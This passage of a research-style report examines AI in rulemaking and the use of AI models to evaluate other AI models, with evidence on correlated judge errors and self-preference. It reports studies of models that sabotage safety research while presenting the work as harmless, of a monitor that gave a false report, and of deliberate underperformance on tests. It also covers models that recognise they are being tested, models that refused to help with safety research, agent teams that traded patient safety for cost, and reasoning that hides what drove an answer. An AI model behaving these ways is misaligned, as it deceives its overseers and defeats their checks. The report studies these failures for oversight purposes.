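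Bad reasoning can pass a source check too. A memo might cite a real study in which a filter stopped 95% of harmful requests, and conclude that the filter makes a model safe to release. The citation is accurate, but an attacker who can try 50 times, with an independent 5% chance of success each time, has a 92% chance of getting through at least once. To catch the error, the reviewer has to know how attackers behave, which the study may not explain.

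Ascher gives a legal example of the same difficulty. A lawyer can easily verify a model's conclusion that a rule is consistent with one court decision, but checking it against all relevant decisions is much harder because the lawyer would have to redo the research. A proper check can therefore take as much work as the model was supposed to save, so people are strongly tempted to skip it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of generative AI in medical education, reports that people defer to a machine more as its output becomes harder to verify. If officials behave the same way, they will examine a model's citations more critically than its arguments.

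The fake references in South Africa showed that nobody had checked the sources, but they are little help in judging the rest of the draft. The department claimed that the substance was unaffected, and Malatsi later told Parliament that people had not widely contested it before the scandal. But the draft had been public for only two weeks, so the lack of widespread objections is weak evidence that the policy had no gaps.

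### Faster drafts and the same reviewers

Two American cases show what happens to review when AI speeds up drafting. Both concern rulemaking in general, but an AI regulator that used the same methods would face the same problem.

The US Department of Transportation planned to use Google's Gemini to write regulations, according to ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation that obtained department records and interviewed six staff members. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted to go from an idea to a complete draft, ready for review by the White House's regulatory office, in 30 days. He thought it should take no more than 20 minutes to get a draft from Gemini. "We want good enough," he said, according to meeting notes, adding that the department was "flooding the zone". The department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which was still unpublished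 at the time.

In December 2025, more than 100 employees watched a demonstration in which the presenter told them that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. He typed in keywords on a topic from the audience, and Gemini produced something that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking. One staff member recalled that it lacked the rule itself, the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations. The presenter was not very worried about hallucinations because he expected staff to correct them.

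It is reasonable to want faster rulemaking, since federal rules can take years to write and an out-of-date safety standard can hurt people too. A 30-day schedule with a 20-minute draft could leave the department more time for review than it has now, depending on how many drafts it produces and how many people can review them. The department has lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since January 2025, including more than 100 lawyers. Suppose an office has 600 hours a month for review and each rule needs 60, so it can review ten drafts properly. If Gemini lets the office produce 30, each gets 20 hours, and the office will miss more mistakes even if the model makes no more of them than a human drafter would.

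Congress has already run into this limit. In the House Office of Legislative Counsel, nonpartisan lawyers turn members' ideas into bills. *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Politico investigation based on interviews with eight current and former officials. Congressional staff and outside groups now send the office text from Claude and ChatGPT, and the lawyers reportedly need longer to repair it than to write the bill from scratch. That comparison comes from one unnamed person who has advised the office, so it is an informed impression rather than a measurement. Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol* mentions wrong terms and incorrect citations among the faults.

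The office was busy before this. It prepared 30,494 bills and 21,484 amendments in the Congress of 2023 and 2024. Divided among its present staff of 78 attorneys, that would be about 390 bills and 275 amendments each. Gizmodo reports that requests were 72% higher in 2025 than in 2023, although that figure does not separate AI-written requests from the rest. The office has hired many more attorneys, but its attorneys' average experience has fallen by 22% since 2019–2020.

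Wade Ballou, who led the office until 2024, expects AI to miss details such as whether a benefit should be a tax credit or a tax deduction. A credit reduces the tax bill, while a deduction reduces taxable income, so for someone who pays tax at 22%, a $1,000 credit is worth $1,000 and a $1,000 deduction is worth $220. Either word can look right in a sentence, so a reviewer who doesn't know what the member of Congress intended cannot tell which is correct.

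Human drafters make these mistakes too, as TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) points out. In the decades after the Second World War, the House's chief tax drafter, Ward Hussey, questioned staff at length about what they wanted and what would follow from it before anyone wrote legal text. From the mid-1990s, the main tax committee required legal text first. A chatbot takes this further by supplying a complete bill before anyone has settled the policy. The post's author is fairly optimistic that staff could also recover some of what they lost by using AI to question a proposal over several rounds instead of asking once for a finished bill.

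Politico found no confirmed case of either chamber of Congress voting on a bill written entirely by AI, according to NV's *U.S. lawmakers increasingly use AI to write legislative proposals*. Transformer's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* reports that no regulation requires a human drafter. Protection therefore depends largely on how well the lawyers who read the text catch a model's mistakes.

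### How well people catch a model's mistakes

Researchers have tested in welfare offices, courts and hospitals whether trained people reject a machine's wrong answers. None of the experiments described here involved people writing rules for AI, but every human review depends on the reviewer rejecting wrong answers.

The most informative study is *LLMs in social services*, by Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026). They gave 125 caseworkers from non-profits in Los Angeles 45 difficult questions about who qualifies for food stamps. A control group of 31 worked alone, and the other 94 saw a suggestion with each question. The researchers had prepared the suggestions and decided how many would be wrong, from none to nearly half, but the caseworkers believed that the suggestions came from a chatbot.

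Caseworkers on their own answered 49% of the questions correctly. With a chatbot that was right at least 96% of the time, they got 76%. Even the worst chatbots, which were right 53% to 73% of the time, raised the average by 8 percentage points. But wrong suggestions hurt accuracy, especially on questions that caseworkers could usually answer without help. The table shows results for the 35 questions that came with a wrong suggestion for at least some participants. The last column, calculated from the other three, gives the accuracy a chatbot would need to help more than it hurt.

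| Difficulty | Correct without AI | Correct after a right suggestion | Correct after a wrong suggestion | Chatbot accuracy needed to help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% | 81% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% | 56% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% | 17% |

The easy row comes from only four questions, so its numbers are rough. The pattern is still plausible, and for a regulator it means that AI helps officials most with subjects they know little about, where they are also least able to recognise its errors. A mediocre tool can make their work worse in subjects they know well.

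The caseworkers could barely tell how accurate their chatbot was. The correlation between its perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They also rejected good advice. On hard questions, caseworkers whose chatbot was always right still answered only 65% correctly. Gosciak and colleagues call this underreliance. Telling reviewers to be more suspicious could therefore lower accuracy as well as raise it.

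Experienced people are also misled by wrong AI suggestions, though less often. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. A real product might be wrong less often, and its users might trust it even more. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on judging tutoring sessions, trained tutors who saw a wrong AI label gave the wrong answer 66% of the time, compared with 76% for members of the public.

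Other results are more encouraging. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool that helps people check whether a case meets the requirements for a default judgment, which a court gives when the defendant fails to respond. Reviewers caught most of the tool's mistakes but accepted some, and people with the tool generally did better than people alone or the tool alone. This is probably the most relevant of the favourable results for a governance body, because checking a file against a list of legal requirements is much like checking whether a company has complied with a rule.

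Sometimes AI makes little difference to officials' work. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, built a system to help Colorado officials decide unemployment claims by suggesting follow-up questions for the claimant and the employer. The officials rated it highly, and its questions were much better than those in the state's old records. But in a randomised trial on real past cases, officials with the system worked no better and no faster than those without it. If the state had relied on user satisfaction or compared the system only with its old records, it would have concluded that the system worked.

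People working without AI often have high error rates too. Magesh and colleagues cite estimates that 20% to 40% of decisions in the US Labor Department's workers' compensation system and 44% of food stamp denials are wrong. It would be unfair to expect AI to be perfect when the officials it assists are not. A comparable error rate for human-written rules on AI would be hard to calculate, because there is no agreed list of correct answers to check them against.

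The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that how strongly people defer to a machine also appears to vary with the task, the software's design and whether they have to answer for the result. So the percentages from a mammography study cannot be applied to a regulator's office. In deciding individual cases, a tool that raises accuracy from 49% to 76% is a large improvement even if it misleads some people, because each mistake affects one client, who may be able to appeal. But a mistake in a rule applies to every company the rule covers until somebody notices it and amends the text.

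## When AI systems evaluate other AI systems

A reviewer who cannot reliably catch a model's mistakes might use a second model to look for them. AI companies already do this on a large scale when they test new models for safety. The second model helps only if it detects the first one's mistakes, which is doubtful when both learned from similar text by similar methods.

### How an AI evaluator works

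The simplest AI evaluator is a grader. It receives a transcript of what another model wrote and did, along with a rubric describing good and bad behaviour, and returns a score, often with a short explanation. Suppose a company wants to know how often a new model deletes files without permission. It runs the model on 1,000 coding tasks, and the grader marks 12 transcripts as violations. Staff read those 12 and agree that nine are violations, so the company reports a rate of 0.9%. No human has read the other 988 transcripts, so the figure is correct only if the grader missed nothing.

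An auditing agent carries out more of the evaluation itself. Anthropic's agent, Petri, starts from a short instruction about what behaviour to look for, sets up a situation in which it might appear, and interacts with the model under test. Petri produces scores for each transcript, average scores for the model and a summary report. The people deciding whether to release the model may see little more than the averages and the summary. An agency could use the same output to choose which company to investigate.

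False alarms waste staff time, but someone who reads the transcript will usually discover them, whereas nobody has a reason to look again when the evaluator misses a fault.

### What auditing agents catch

To measure an auditor's accuracy, researchers need models whose faults they already know. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code. They also included two versions without this training. Petri then generated about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 instructions. Sam Bowman, who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to work out which models were saboteurs and classified all five correctly.

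On its own, the agent identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had scored individual transcripts correctly almost every time, but its summaries left out the evidence on the other two, and their average scores looked normal. In a hypothetical case where ten of 2,100 transcripts score 10 for sabotage and the rest average 2, the overall average is 2.04. Bowman found most of the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. A regulator that received only the averages and the summary would have had no good reason to suspect two of the three models.

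The test was easy in that the saboteurs made no attempt to hide, but even the two innocent models behaved worse than the Claude models that Anthropic releases, which made it unusually hard to tell them apart from the saboteurs. Treutlein and colleagues think the agent would have succeeded alone if the comparison had been with the released Sonnet 4.5.

Auditors do less well when the sabotage is in research code. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a digest of recent papers, describes a test on 11 sabotaged codebases from AI safety research. The best AI auditor had an AUROC of 0.77, meaning it would rate a random sabotaged codebase as more suspicious than a random honest one 77% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. People with AI help scored slightly lower than the best AI alone, so Bowman's success doesn't show that adding any human reviewer will improve an audit.

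### Two checkers that miss the same faults

Two AI evaluators that each miss 10% of faults will together miss only 1% if their misses are unrelated. But a fault that one evaluator misses is often hard for the other to catch too, so the pair will often miss more than 1%.

Let *p* be the share of faults that each checker misses and *r* the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if the checkers always miss the same faults. Record a miss as 1 and a catch as 0. Each checker's record then has variance *p*(1 − *p*), and the covariance of the two records is the chance that both miss minus *p*². Correlation is covariance divided by variance when the two variances are equal, so

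chance that both miss = *p*² + *r* · *p*(1 − *p*).

With *p* at 10%, the first term is 1% and the second is *r* times 9%. At a correlation of 0.5, both checkers miss 5.5% of faults. The second checker still helps, since the first alone would miss 10%. But an official who assumed the misses were unrelated would expect 10 faults in every 1,000 to get past both, when the actual number would be 55. If the first checker misses a fault, the second has a 55% chance of missing it too.

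| Correlation between misses | Both miss, if each misses 10% | Both miss, if each misses 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 0.26 | 3.3% | 1.5% |
| 0.36 | 4.2% | 2.0% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 2.6% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 5.0% |

### How much models' errors overlap

The correlations of 0.26 and 0.36 in the table come from real models. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had 15 models from five families judge whether claims were true. They took the verdicts from probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity instead of its written answer. With one type of probe, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families.

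This difference had little effect on how many false claims got past both models. Both models accepted 9.8% of false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9% in mixed pairs. With another type of probe, the mixed pairs did slightly worse. The small effect is consistent with the formula. When each checker misses 10% of faults, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 prevents about one joint miss per 100 faults, while halving each checker's own miss rate prevents more than two. Gorbett and colleagues tested models with downloadable weights on simple claims, and they note that errors may be more correlated when one model judges text that another has written.

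More capable models tend to make more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The overlap was greater for models from the same company, and for more accurate models even when they came from different companies. More accurate checkers can still work better together despite the extra overlap. In the table, two checkers that each miss 5% with a correlation of 0.5 both miss the same 2.6%, which is less than the share missed by both checkers when each misses 10% with a correlation of 0.26.

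Adding many more evaluators does not solve the problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. Under a standard formula from survey statistics, *k* judges with average correlation *r* provide as much information as *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent votes. The nine models were therefore worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. Even an unlimited number of judges with this average correlation would be worth fewer than three.

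The panel's majority verdict was right on 72% of the items, whereas Kohli calculated that independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, far from the near-certainty one might expect from nine matching verdicts. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of these errors are disputed interpretations. Governance bodies would have the same difficulty judging whether a model's reply was deceptive.

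Panels of AI judges can still be useful. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels for online shops, a panel of 21 judges provided only about as much information as 2.6 independent judges, but it outperformed every individual judge. The correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within the same model family and 0.34 across different families, a larger gap than in Gorbett's study, so adding a judge from a new family helped more than giving an existing judge a new prompt. The benefit of requiring judges from different families therefore depends on the task.

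Changing the type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with a cheaper and faster kind of judge and finds that the two tend to err on the same cases. The judges may share habits from training, or the rubric may leave some of its conventions unstated, so that every judge misreads it in the same way. The data do not show which explanation is correct. If the rubric is at fault, rewriting it may help more than adding another evaluator.

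All these studies had an answer key, which a regulator examining a new model usually lacks. Gorbett and colleagues partly solve this by giving each evaluator a claim and its opposite in separate questions. An evaluator that agrees both that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72 must be wrong about one of them. If two evaluators both accept both claims, they share an error, and this can be proved without knowing the answer. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted in their written verdicts were false, and the check could prove that at least 2% to 11% were false. The check cannot detect an evaluator that accepts a false claim and rejects its true opposite, so passing it is only weak evidence of accuracy.

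### Judges that favour their own answers

Correlated errors can look like favouritism. If a judge and another model make the same error, the judge will mark the other model's wrong answer as correct. Kim and colleagues found that, for this reason, judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. Judges also underrated models more accurate than themselves, because a judge cannot give credit for a correct answer to a question it gets wrong itself.

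Brundage proposes having many copies of an older model examine a newer one, but in a test for a dangerous ability, the older model may score the newer one too low and make it seem safer than it is. Tests that a computer can check, such as whether a program runs, avoid this problem.

AI judges can also favor their own way of writing. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical questions, every model ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding which model had written each answer removed only about 8% of the bias, so the bias apparently came mostly from the answers themselves. A regulator therefore can't rely on hiding the names to remove it.

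Other results differ. Of the 20 models tested in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), eight favoured their own output, nine marked it down and three showed no measurable bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked its own output down the most. *CAREBench* (2026), a set of child-safety tests graded by three models, shows no strong tendency for judges to be lenient towards their own family. Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers measure bias. A common difficulty, discussed in *Who Judges Matters* (2026), is that a model may prefer its own family's answers because they are better. A fair test therefore has to compare the judge's score with an independent measure of quality. Because bias varies so much between models and tasks, a governance body would need to measure it for the evaluator it plans to use.

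### Claude as the evaluator of Claude

According to Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, staff used the model extensively to debug the software that was testing it, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. Anthropic recognised that a misaligned model could use such access to influence how its own abilities were measured. It also warned that teams in a hurry may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

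An honest mistake could distort the results just as much. Suppose a test has 100 tasks, the software crashes on 20 of them and the model solves 60 of the other 80. The model scores 75% if the company leaves out the crashes and 60% if it counts them as failures. If the company's threshold for concern is 70%, a mistake in one line of scoring code could change whether the model crosses it.

Anthropic gave two reasons for thinking the risk was not significant in this case. It believes models trained by its current methods are unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals of their own, and it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* calls this circular, because the tool used to look for the problem may be causing it. That objection is fair for any result that passed through software the model had repaired, but it applies less to the rest of the evidence.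 The company's conclusion that Opus 4.6 could not automate research relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could fully replace an entry-level researcher. These opinions did not depend on the test software, although the employees were judging their own company's product.

The card says Anthropic was monitoring the risk and developing mitigations, but does not name the mitigations. It does describe more general checks. A separate internal team criticised the report on the model's abilities, outside specialists tested the model, and the company also prepared a report on the risk of sabotage. METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. METR was less satisfied with some of the supporting claims and suspected that similar behaviours might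 remain undetected. It recommended investigating evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, more deeply.

Outside testing also has limits. According to *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, the independent evaluator Apollo Research could not produce meaningful results on Opus 4.6 because the model recognised its tests too often. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, a long commentary on the model's system card, complains that outside testers had only days and that most of the card consists of Claude evaluating Claude with minimal or no human supervision. Four AI models, including Opus 4.6 itself, helped draft and check *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, an irony the paper acknowledges.

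The same issue arose again in May 2026 with Claude Opus 4.8. Its predecessor, Opus 4.7, summarised the new model's training transcripts to help staff look for worrying behaviour, and scored how well the new model followed Anthropic's written principles. A version of Opus 4.7 without safety training helped to run the automated audit of about 2,600 sessions. Another Claude model, Mythos Preview, did much of the remaining work on the audit and then reviewed a near-final draft of the assessment. Its review found the draft mostly accurate but recommended that the company acknowledge that none of the tests looked for a model gaming its training.

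Anthropic accepted that scores from Opus 4.7 might reflect its biases. It tested whether Opus 4.7 gave higher marks when told that the work was Claude's, and concluded that favouritism was not a large influence. Critics of the card object that this test measures favouritism towards a label, and that the more serious danger is that the two models reason alike and overlook the same things. The medical study supports the objection, because most of the bias there remained when the judges did not know who had written what.

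Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Opus 4.8 in-house, but the UK AI Security Institute and Andon Labs, a private evaluator, also tested the model, which gives Anthropic's conclusions some independent support. Agreement among several Claude models should still count for less than one would expect from the number of evaluations, though this is not evidence that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

### Would a model sabotage safety research?

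Shared errors and biased scores can occur without the model intending them. A model with its own aims might deliberately weaken research meant to control it or its successors. Someone could also train a model to favour a particular company, a danger that falls under regulatory capture.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has looked directly for this kind of sabotage. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) reports that tests found no sabotage by GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, but some of these models often refused to help with safety research. Refusing is less dangerous than quietly doing the work badly, because staff can see a refusal and give the work to someone else.

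UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* summarises a later round of tests on early versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, as well as on Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Each model acted as a research agent inside an AI company and carried out whole tasks without human help. The 297 scenarios varied in the purpose and method of the research and in whether it threatened the continued operation of the model under test. AI graders searched the transcripts for sabotage, and staff reviewed the cases they flagged and attributed them all to grader error. No model sabotaged the research on its own initiative, and the two newest almost never refused to help.

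UK AISI then ran a harder version of the test, in which another model wrote the beginning of a sabotage attempt and the model under test had to continue as if the earlier work were its own. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4%, Opus 4.6 3% and Opus 4.7 never. In 65% of the cases where Mythos Preview continued and the earlier work included reasoning about sabotage, its own reasoning discussed sabotage while it presented its work as harmless. The figure for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 was 5% to 8%. The institute does not know why Mythos Preview differed from the others. Few models will be in this position in practice, but it could happen when one agent takes over another's half-finished work.

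The absence of spontaneous sabotage is the most relevant result for a body that wants to use these models. It is somewhat reassuring, but a rare tendency could have gone undetected. If a model behaved properly in 297 tasks drawn at random from real work, its true rate of sabotage could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. The scenarios were not a random sample, so the real uncertainty is greater. All the models could also tell the scenarios from ordinary use when asked, and a model that recognises a test may behave better in it.

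Artificial tests can also make models look worse than they are. Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar (2026) at Google DeepMind found that Gemini models misbehaved in about 2% to 3% of simulated runs, often because they went too far in playing a role or pursuing a goal. When the researchers made the setting more realistic and removed hints that encouraged misbehaviour, the rate fell close to zero. This doesn't show whether the models behave well in realistic work or were just less likely to suspect a test, but it is a reason not to assume that every failure in a simulation predicts one in real use.

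There is less evidence on whether a model would knowingly be lenient toward another model. In the auditing experiment by Treutlein and colleagues, one of the two innocent models gave a clearly false and misleading report while acting as a monitor. Bowman found no other clear case of sabotage by that model. A single transcript cannot establish the model's motive, but false reports from a monitor are a problem whatever their cause.

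### Deliberate underperformance

A model could also influence governance by deliberately doing badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. On Anthropic's long virology tasks, for example, a model that could score 0.85 but deliberately scored 0.60 would fall below the 0.80 mark and attract less attention than it should.

In UK AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, a red team trained five models, some to underperform on certain tests and others as decoys, and a blue team tried ten methods to tell them apart. Questioning the models was unsuccessful, and so was reading transcripts, whether by hand or with automated tools. This matters for AI evaluators in particular, because most of them work only from transcripts. Probes of the models' internal activity were more promising at first, but the red team made them give false alarms.

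Further training worked better. When the blue team trained a model on a single correct example from the test, the model's full ability returned in every case. Models that had not held back also improved, so the method could not show which models had. That may be acceptable for a decision about a capability threshold, because the regulator mainly needs to know what the model can do, and the score after training shows that. But knowing that a model had held back would also be important, since that model might be deceptive in other ways.

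The method requires tasks with a clear correct answer and permission to train the model, which outside evaluators often lack. The experiment was also partly artificial, because the red team built the underperformance into the models. UK AISI suggests that a model that decided for itself when to underperform might have to reason about it, which could make it easier to catch. An AI evaluator might also underperform, by reporting fewer faults than it finds. The experiment provides only indirect evidence about this, because the institute's models were taking tests rather than grading them.

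### Teams of agents

A company could split an evaluation among several agents, with one writing the tests, another running them, a third grading the transcripts and a fourth summarising the results. Each agent might do its own job properly but leave a serious problem to the others to deal with. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and first studied it in groups of bystanders who failed to help in an emergency.

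Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested whether it happens among AI agents. One of their tasks has a similar conflict between safety and cost, although they did not study evaluation. The agents had to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost at or below $1,000.

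These goals were incompatible. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to treat at least 27. Even if it treated nobody else, the average cost would be $1,445. The researchers compared a single agent's choice with that of a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model.

Teams usually sacrificed more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the team's detection rate for sepsis was about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, equivalent to missing another 16 or 17 of the 28 patients. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was smallest with Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and ranged from 12 to 17 points with the other models. A good result from a single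 agent, or from a team on a different task, therefore doesn't reliably predict how a team will behave.

In the sepsis task, agents in teams were less likely to run the finished software on real data, notice that it was missing patients and try to fix it. When Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for these three behaviours, the single agent's average advantage fell from 24 points to 4. This is good evidence that diffusion of responsibility caused much of the harm in that task. The link was weaker in the news task, where the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

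Having agents review each other's work, even with instructions to look for safety problems, did not consistently bring the teams back to the single agent's standard, and neither did giving them a group chat. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and put one agent in charge of meeting them, with authority to change any part of the software. Telling every agent that it was responsible for safety did not work as well. An audit team that gives every agent the same general duty to report problems may also need to make someone specifically responsible for reading the worst transcripts.

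In a third set of tasks, writing consulting proposals, the gap was clear with Opus 4.1, smaller with Opus 4.7, and smaller still with the other models. All the agents were Claude models, so teams built on other companies' models may behave differently. The researchers also used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to identify the agents' behaviour in the sepsis transcripts and to grade the proposals. It had each team's results before it read the sepsis transcripts, which could have influenced its findings, although it had to support each one with an exact quotation. The sepsis safety scores do not have this weakness because they are based on a count of the patients the software missed.

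## Decisions whose reasons cannot be checked

Anyone can check a quotation by searching the transcript it came from, but it is much harder to check why an AI system, or an official who relied on it, reached a particular judgement. This matters because regulators usually owe the public and the companies they regulate an explanation for their decisions.

Suppose an agency must decide which AI models need outside testing before release. A language model recommends a threshold, and the agency adopts it and publishes 150 pages of reasons. An outsider who wants to check those reasons may face three separate obstacles.

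| Obstacle | How it might look in this case | What the outsider cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can see how the model reached its output | The document cites accident statistics, but the model picked the number because a similar one appeared in its instructions | Whether the stated reason produced the decision |
| The agency does not disclose that it used a model | The document carries an official's signature and looks like any other | Whether staff tested and supervised the model, since nobody knows to ask |
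| The reasoning is too long or technical to follow | The threshold rests on a statistical analysis with hundreds of assumptions | Whether the reasoning is sound |

Removing one obstacle can make another worse. If the agency published every prompt and draft, its use of AI would no longer be secret, but the record might grow to several thousand pages.

### Why a stated reason may not be the real one

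A language model's explanation of its answer is more generated text, and it need not match the computation that produced the answer. Many current models write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer. Coming first does not prove that the reasoning caused the answer, though it can make the reasoning seem more trustworthy than an explanation given afterwards.

Researchers call a chain of thought unfaithful when it does not reflect what the model computed. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways this can happen, and no single test detects all of them. First, the model may settle on an answer as soon as it reads the prompt and then write a justification. Researchers can detect this by planting a clue and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. Second, the model may need the extra text to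 carry out its computation while the words describe something else. To test for this, researchers change or delete steps and check whether the answer changes. Third, the model may encode information in its choice of words, in which case its performance should drop when someone paraphrases the text.

### What the experiments found

Most of the evidence comes from experiments that plant hints in questions. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with hints toward a particular answer, such as a remark about what the user believed. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so a detailed explanation is not necessarily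 a more honest one.

Young repeated the experiment on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers. The worst model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning for 39.7% of its changed answers, and the best did so for 89.9%. This rate depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. Hints about the user's own opinion are probably the most relevant to a governance body, because an official may tell the model which result the leadership prefers. When these hints changed an answer, the models acknowledged them 53.9% of the time on average.

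A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' thinking text but only 28.6% of their final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) studies this gap and warns that it reduces the value of monitoring. An agency that publishes only the finished memo would leave out the more informative thinking text. It might not have that text, since developers have reasons to withhold raw chains of thought, including the risk that competitors will train their own models on them.

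These rates are rough. When Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. On hints about the user's opinion, some methods agreed with each other little more often than they would by chance. A multiple-choice question with a planted hint is also much simpler than a policy memo, where dozens of considerations may influence the result.

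In an experiment closer to office work, *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested models that were told to report a source faithfully but sometimes misreported it. On what the study calls opposing sources, 65% of Claude Sonnet's chains of thought argued that the source was misinformation before the model misreported it. GPT-4o's most common failure was to discuss the document's structure and change the content without comment. DeepSeek-V3 was faithful in 81% of cases. The same problem could arise when an agency has a model summarise public comments on a draft AI rule. If a comment argues that officials exaggerate some danger, decision-makers might receive a softened version. The model's reasoning would look responsible to anyone who did not know it had been told to report the comment accurately.

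### Explanations that are still useful

An unfaithful explanation can still contain information. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next. A model might judge that one patient has heart disease and explain why. A second model then predicts the first model's verdict on a similar patient, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

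gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

The gain is the share of errors removed, so a rise in accuracy from 70% to 80% is a gain of 0.10 / 0.30, or about 33%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations that other models, even stronger ones, wrote for the same answers. This suggests that a model's explanations draw on some information about its own decision-making that an outside observer lacks.

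But 5% to 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predicting models got the next case wrong after reading them. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between going straight ahead, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It went straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, which would kill the four men.

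Such explanations are more useful to a regulator when the decision recurs often. If a model checks thousands of companies' reports against the same requirements, staff can test its explanations on many similar cases and learn how far to trust them. But setting a risk threshold is a single decision, and knowing that about 93% of a model's explanations are not highly misleading doesn't tell staff whether the explanation for that threshold is highly misleading.

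Chain of thought may also be getting less informative. Davies and Bearman cite OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, shows "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability". Monitorability is how well a reader can catch problems by reading the reasoning. Astra can do many more tasks without writing any reasoning, and it has more control over what its reasoning text contains. Google DeepMind also finds its newest model harder to monitor, though it still considers the reasoning legible and informative. Anthropic's audits still show unfaithful reasoning, but less of it in more powerful models. No leading developer publishes tests for all three kinds of unfaithfulness, so a governance body choosing between models cannot yet compare them on faithfulness.

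### What interpretability research can add

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal activity instead of its words. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* describes research that used this approach to show that models sometimes settle on an answer early and then keep writing reasoning as if they were still deciding, which a reader could not have known from the text alone.

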